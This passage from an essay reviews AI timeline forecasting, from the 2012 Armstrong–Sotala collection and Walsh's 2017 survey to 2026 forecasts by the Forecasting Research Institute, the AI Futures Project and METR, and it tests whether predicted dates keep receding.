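The collection also drew heavily on a few social circles. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned it, later sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned version. He attributes five to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He says these groups supplied about 70% of the total. He counts 29 predictions from everyone else, but that would bring the total to 75, so he probably meant 19.

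Many of these forecasts were easy for the searchers to find. Most of Kruel's interviews, for example, appeared on LessWrong, a site the Singularity Institute had created. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in this one. His advice applies more to the cluster than to the disagreement, because a wider search could easily have moved the peak but would hardly have made forecasts 50 years apart agree.

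Disagreement shows that many individual forecasts are wrong but, as AI Impacts argues, it doesn't show that forecasts are useless when taken together. If some people guess too early and others too late, the middle of their guesses may be close to the truth even though few of the guesses are. This works only if the errors roughly cancel out. People who share friends, reading and hopes are likely to share errors, so an average of the 2012 collection deserves less trust than an average of 95 independent forecasts would.

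### Comparing experts and the public directly

Surveys can put the same question to experts and non-experts, which avoids having to label old statements. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in January and February 2017. He also got 548 responses from non-experts, who were readers of an article about a poker-playing AI on The Conversation, a website for news and expert opinion from universities. He asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which he defined as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

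| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The non-experts' median date for a 50% chance was more than 20 years earlier than either expert group's. They also thought more occupations were at risk of automation, an average of 36.5 out of 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts. These readers were not typical of the public, since 85% had a degree and all had chosen to read about AI. But the survey contradicts the idea that experts and non-experts give the same dates.

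By contrast, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that 91% of responding staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, so chance cannot explain the 52-point gap.

The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they do not show that experts moved from caution to optimism in nine years. Walsh asked when machines would match people in most professions, while Anthropic asked about a single kind of achievement, which might come earlier. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join a company like Anthropic, and its staff have a stake in its success. They resemble the AGI researchers in Armstrong's table, who were more optimistic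 than the rest of their field.

Staff also have early experience of how AI affects their own work. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff's optimism may therefore come partly from knowledge and partly from selection, and the survey can't separate the two.

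## How forecasters used the work, and how its claims stand in 2026

After 2012, researchers used the paper and the spreadsheet rather than the talk. AI Impacts built its forecasting pages partly on the data, and later reviews for the funder Open Philanthropy and for RAND cited the papers.

### The 2014 paper

Armstrong and Sotala were the first to build on their own results, in a longer 2014 paper written with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The paper covers the 95 timelines in one short section. Most of the rest develops tools for judging any prediction about AI and applies them to five famous cases: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, Kurzweil's 1999 book and Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

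The short section presents the 2012 findings more firmly than the blog posts had. Armstrong and colleagues call the search for predictions "exhaustive", although Armstrong had described the list as "necessarily incomplete". They also give a new figure, the standard deviation of predicted dates up to 2100, which is 26 years overall, 26 for experts and 27 for non-experts. The separate figures for experts and non-experts seem to use the labels that Grace later showed to be wrong.

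One of the new tools is a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which the reader imagines a slightly different history and asks whether the forecaster's rule would still have held. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts the evolution of life and of technology on one accelerating curve, does badly. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, so the curve looks like an accident. Moore's law does much better, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while technological civilisation survived.

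Armstrong and colleagues use their method to derive predictions from an argument by John Searle that contains none. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer running a program would not understand anything either. This puts no limit on what machines can do. But Searle also thought that the AI researchers of 1980 were mistaking labelled symbols for understanding, which Armstrong and colleagues turn into a prediction that the researchers' approach would fail. They count it as correct because the field moved away from that approach. They also derive a prediction that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one copying the mind's functions, and in 2014 they thought it was too early to judge.

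Kurzweil's predictions came up in the talk's question period, and nine volunteers later judged the ones he had made for 2009. They worked down a randomly ordered list and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They rated 27% of the statements they judged true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the remaining 11%. Excluding those, 48% of the verdicts were true or weakly true. A second group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

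Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model of steady exponential growth in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgement. They admit that his score is hard to interpret, because its significance depends on how obvious the predictions were in 1999. They had no rival forecaster's list to compare it with. The score also covers ten-year forecasts about computers and their uses, which may be weak evidence of how well anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

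### AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy

AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, complete to April 2017, lists ten surveys but only one collection of public statements, from 2012. Anyone who used the site to study public predictions therefore relied on Wang and Potter's search, even after AI Impacts had cleaned the data and rejected several of the paper's conclusions.

In 2015 and 2016, Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, which was investigating the risks of advanced AI. He had commissioned the 2012 collection himself, so his use of it does not show that the work had reached new readers. He drew mainly on its theory, citing the paper's version of Shanteau's table as a reason to expect poor forecasts from experts. He says that experts and laypeople alike should give only very wide ranges. His own 70% range for HLMI, which he called unstable,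 was 10 to 120 years. That is wider than Armstrong's 80% range of 5 to 100 years, even though a 70% range should be narrower than an 80% range if both men are equally unsure.

Muehlhauser defined what he was forecasting much more precisely than the 2012 predictors did. His HLMI must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He was confident that nobody would build one within ten years, but admitted that this rested on little more than his gut feeling. Those ten years have now passed, and the forecast appears to have held, because the list includes manual trades as well as office work.

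He also noticed that when he changed another forecaster's mind about part of their reasoning, such as how much past failures should count, their overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that the reasons they gave had never determined the estimate, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts. These were only private conversations, but they bear directly on Armstrong's suspicion that experts' dates come from something other than their expertise, which the mislabelled comparison could not test.

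### RAND's citations in 2026

Sarma and colleagues used the work for several purposes in their RAND study. They cite it for "moving horizon" bias and note that the finding rests on a limited dataset. In an appendix, they omit that caution and attribute the pattern to "early expert surveys", although most of the predictions in the 2012 collection did not come from surveys.

Elsewhere they repeat that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", without mentioning the correction Grace had published almost ten years earlier. Language models drafted most of the study, and each co-author then checked every reference. The quoted words are in the 2012 paper, so those checks could have confirmed the quotation. To find the error, someone would have had to know about a separate post on another website.

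Sarma and colleagues also cite the paper when they rate specific predicted dates as a weak signal and advise planners to prepare for a range of futures. This use is sound because it relies only on the disagreement among the predictions.

### Testing the moving horizon

Later forecasts allow a better test of the moving horizon than the 2012 data did. If people always place AI the same number of years ahead, the predicted date will move one year later every year.

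In 2015, Muehlhauser looked at a chart in which Grace had combined individual predictions with surveys, and judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved later by about a year per year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon when nobody can see a path to it and more than 50 seems overconfident.

The table shows what happened next. Most of the figures come from Sarma and colleagues and from Muehlhauser. The 2026 panel figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other questions).

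| Forecasters | Asked in | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of the most-cited AI scientists | 2013 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 2050 | 37 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI: every task, better than humans | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2070 | 50 |
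| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2033 | 7 |
| Panel of experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | 2050 | 24 |
| Panel of superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | 2047 | 21 |

These figures do not fit a constant horizon. With a constant horizon, the researchers' date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but it stayed almost the same. Over the next year it would have moved from 2060 to 2061, but it moved to 2047. The Metaculus users' date would have been about 2076 by early 2026 if they had kept their 50-year horizon. The only large move to a later date in the table, from 2050 to 2061, came with a change in both the respondents and the milestone.

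Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. That date had also moved earlier, from 2164 the year before. Metaculus's dates are so early partly because its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

Some of the recent medians fall within Armstrong's band. Sarma and colleagues point out that 2047 was still about two decades away in 2023, and ask whether forecasters have broken the old pattern or just shifted it. The panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 raise the same doubt. But the researchers' forecast fell from 38 years away to 24, and Metaculus users' forecast fell from 50 years to 7, passing through the band. If both groups had always said "about 20 years", they would have stayed inside it.

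The panel's dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, which puts 62.5% at about 2057, 31 years ahead and outside the band. The calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

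In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same panel estimated on a ten-point scale how much AI will have changed society by 2040. If its members kept pushing AI's arrival further away, their estimates should have fallen. Instead, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a small test, though, because nine months is a short time and most people's answers changed little.

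### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, forecasts much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

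Automating AI research is a narrower milestone than AGI, so this forecast and the panel's dates could both be right. However, Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% after including the chance that it never comes this century. The definitions differ, and the panel answered six months earlier, but these differences can't reasonably explain such a large gap. Well-informed forecasters still disagree as much as they did in Armstrong's data.

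Forecasters also change their minds quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. By November he had joined the forecast for 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found a similar pattern among other forecasters, who moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in 2026.

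The predicted dates in these forecasts do not steadily recede, but that does not make the forecasts accurate. The forecasters may all be reacting to the same news. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift across surveys, markets and models as a strong signal because the methods are independent, but they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can give them the same errors.

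### How the old predictions are faring

The median date of the 95 predictions in the 2012 collection is 2030, so at least half are not yet due. Fifteen dates had passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote their paper, so at most 32 fall between then and the end of 2029.

The predictions that came due by 2026 have failed unless human-level AI has arrived, and people disagree about whether it has. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2025 that "we built AGIs". In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that its model GPT-6 Astra marked the start of the "AGI era". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is not absurd under a loose definition, and Armstrong counted predictions that used loose definitions.

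The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A prediction of AGI by 2026 could therefore count as correct under OpenAI's usage but decades too early under the panel's. The collection's middle date of 2030 would be almost exactly right if Metaculus users are correct, but about 20 years too early if the panel's experts are.

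Predictions tied to a particular test are easier to score. Turing expected machines to pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations, more often than they chose the real person. Turing was probably too early by a couple of decades, and Kurzweil, who said 2029, looks slightly too late if five minutes of conversation is enough. But even a clear milestone can measure the wrong thing. Few people in 2025 thought this result settled whether AGI had arrived.

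### Better feedback

Forecasters now get the frequent feedback they lacked in 2012, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is unrelated to the horizon of a prediction.

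Forecasters can use these measurements to correct their predictions within weeks. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 90-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

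Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for the 50% time horizon since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models instead reached up to 27 hours, and they put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The comparison is inexact because METR had added harder tasks, but the old trend was clearly too slow.

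Some forecasters also write predictions that they can check early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, as Kurzweil in effect had, but they reported that they had been wrong about the pace. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and brought their predicted dates forward.

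The new feedback is best on tasks where success is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extrapolates from software tasks must still argue that the rest of human ability will follow, much as Armstrong's forecasters had to argue that separate modules would add up to a general intelligence.

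Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the source of the estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's dates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.
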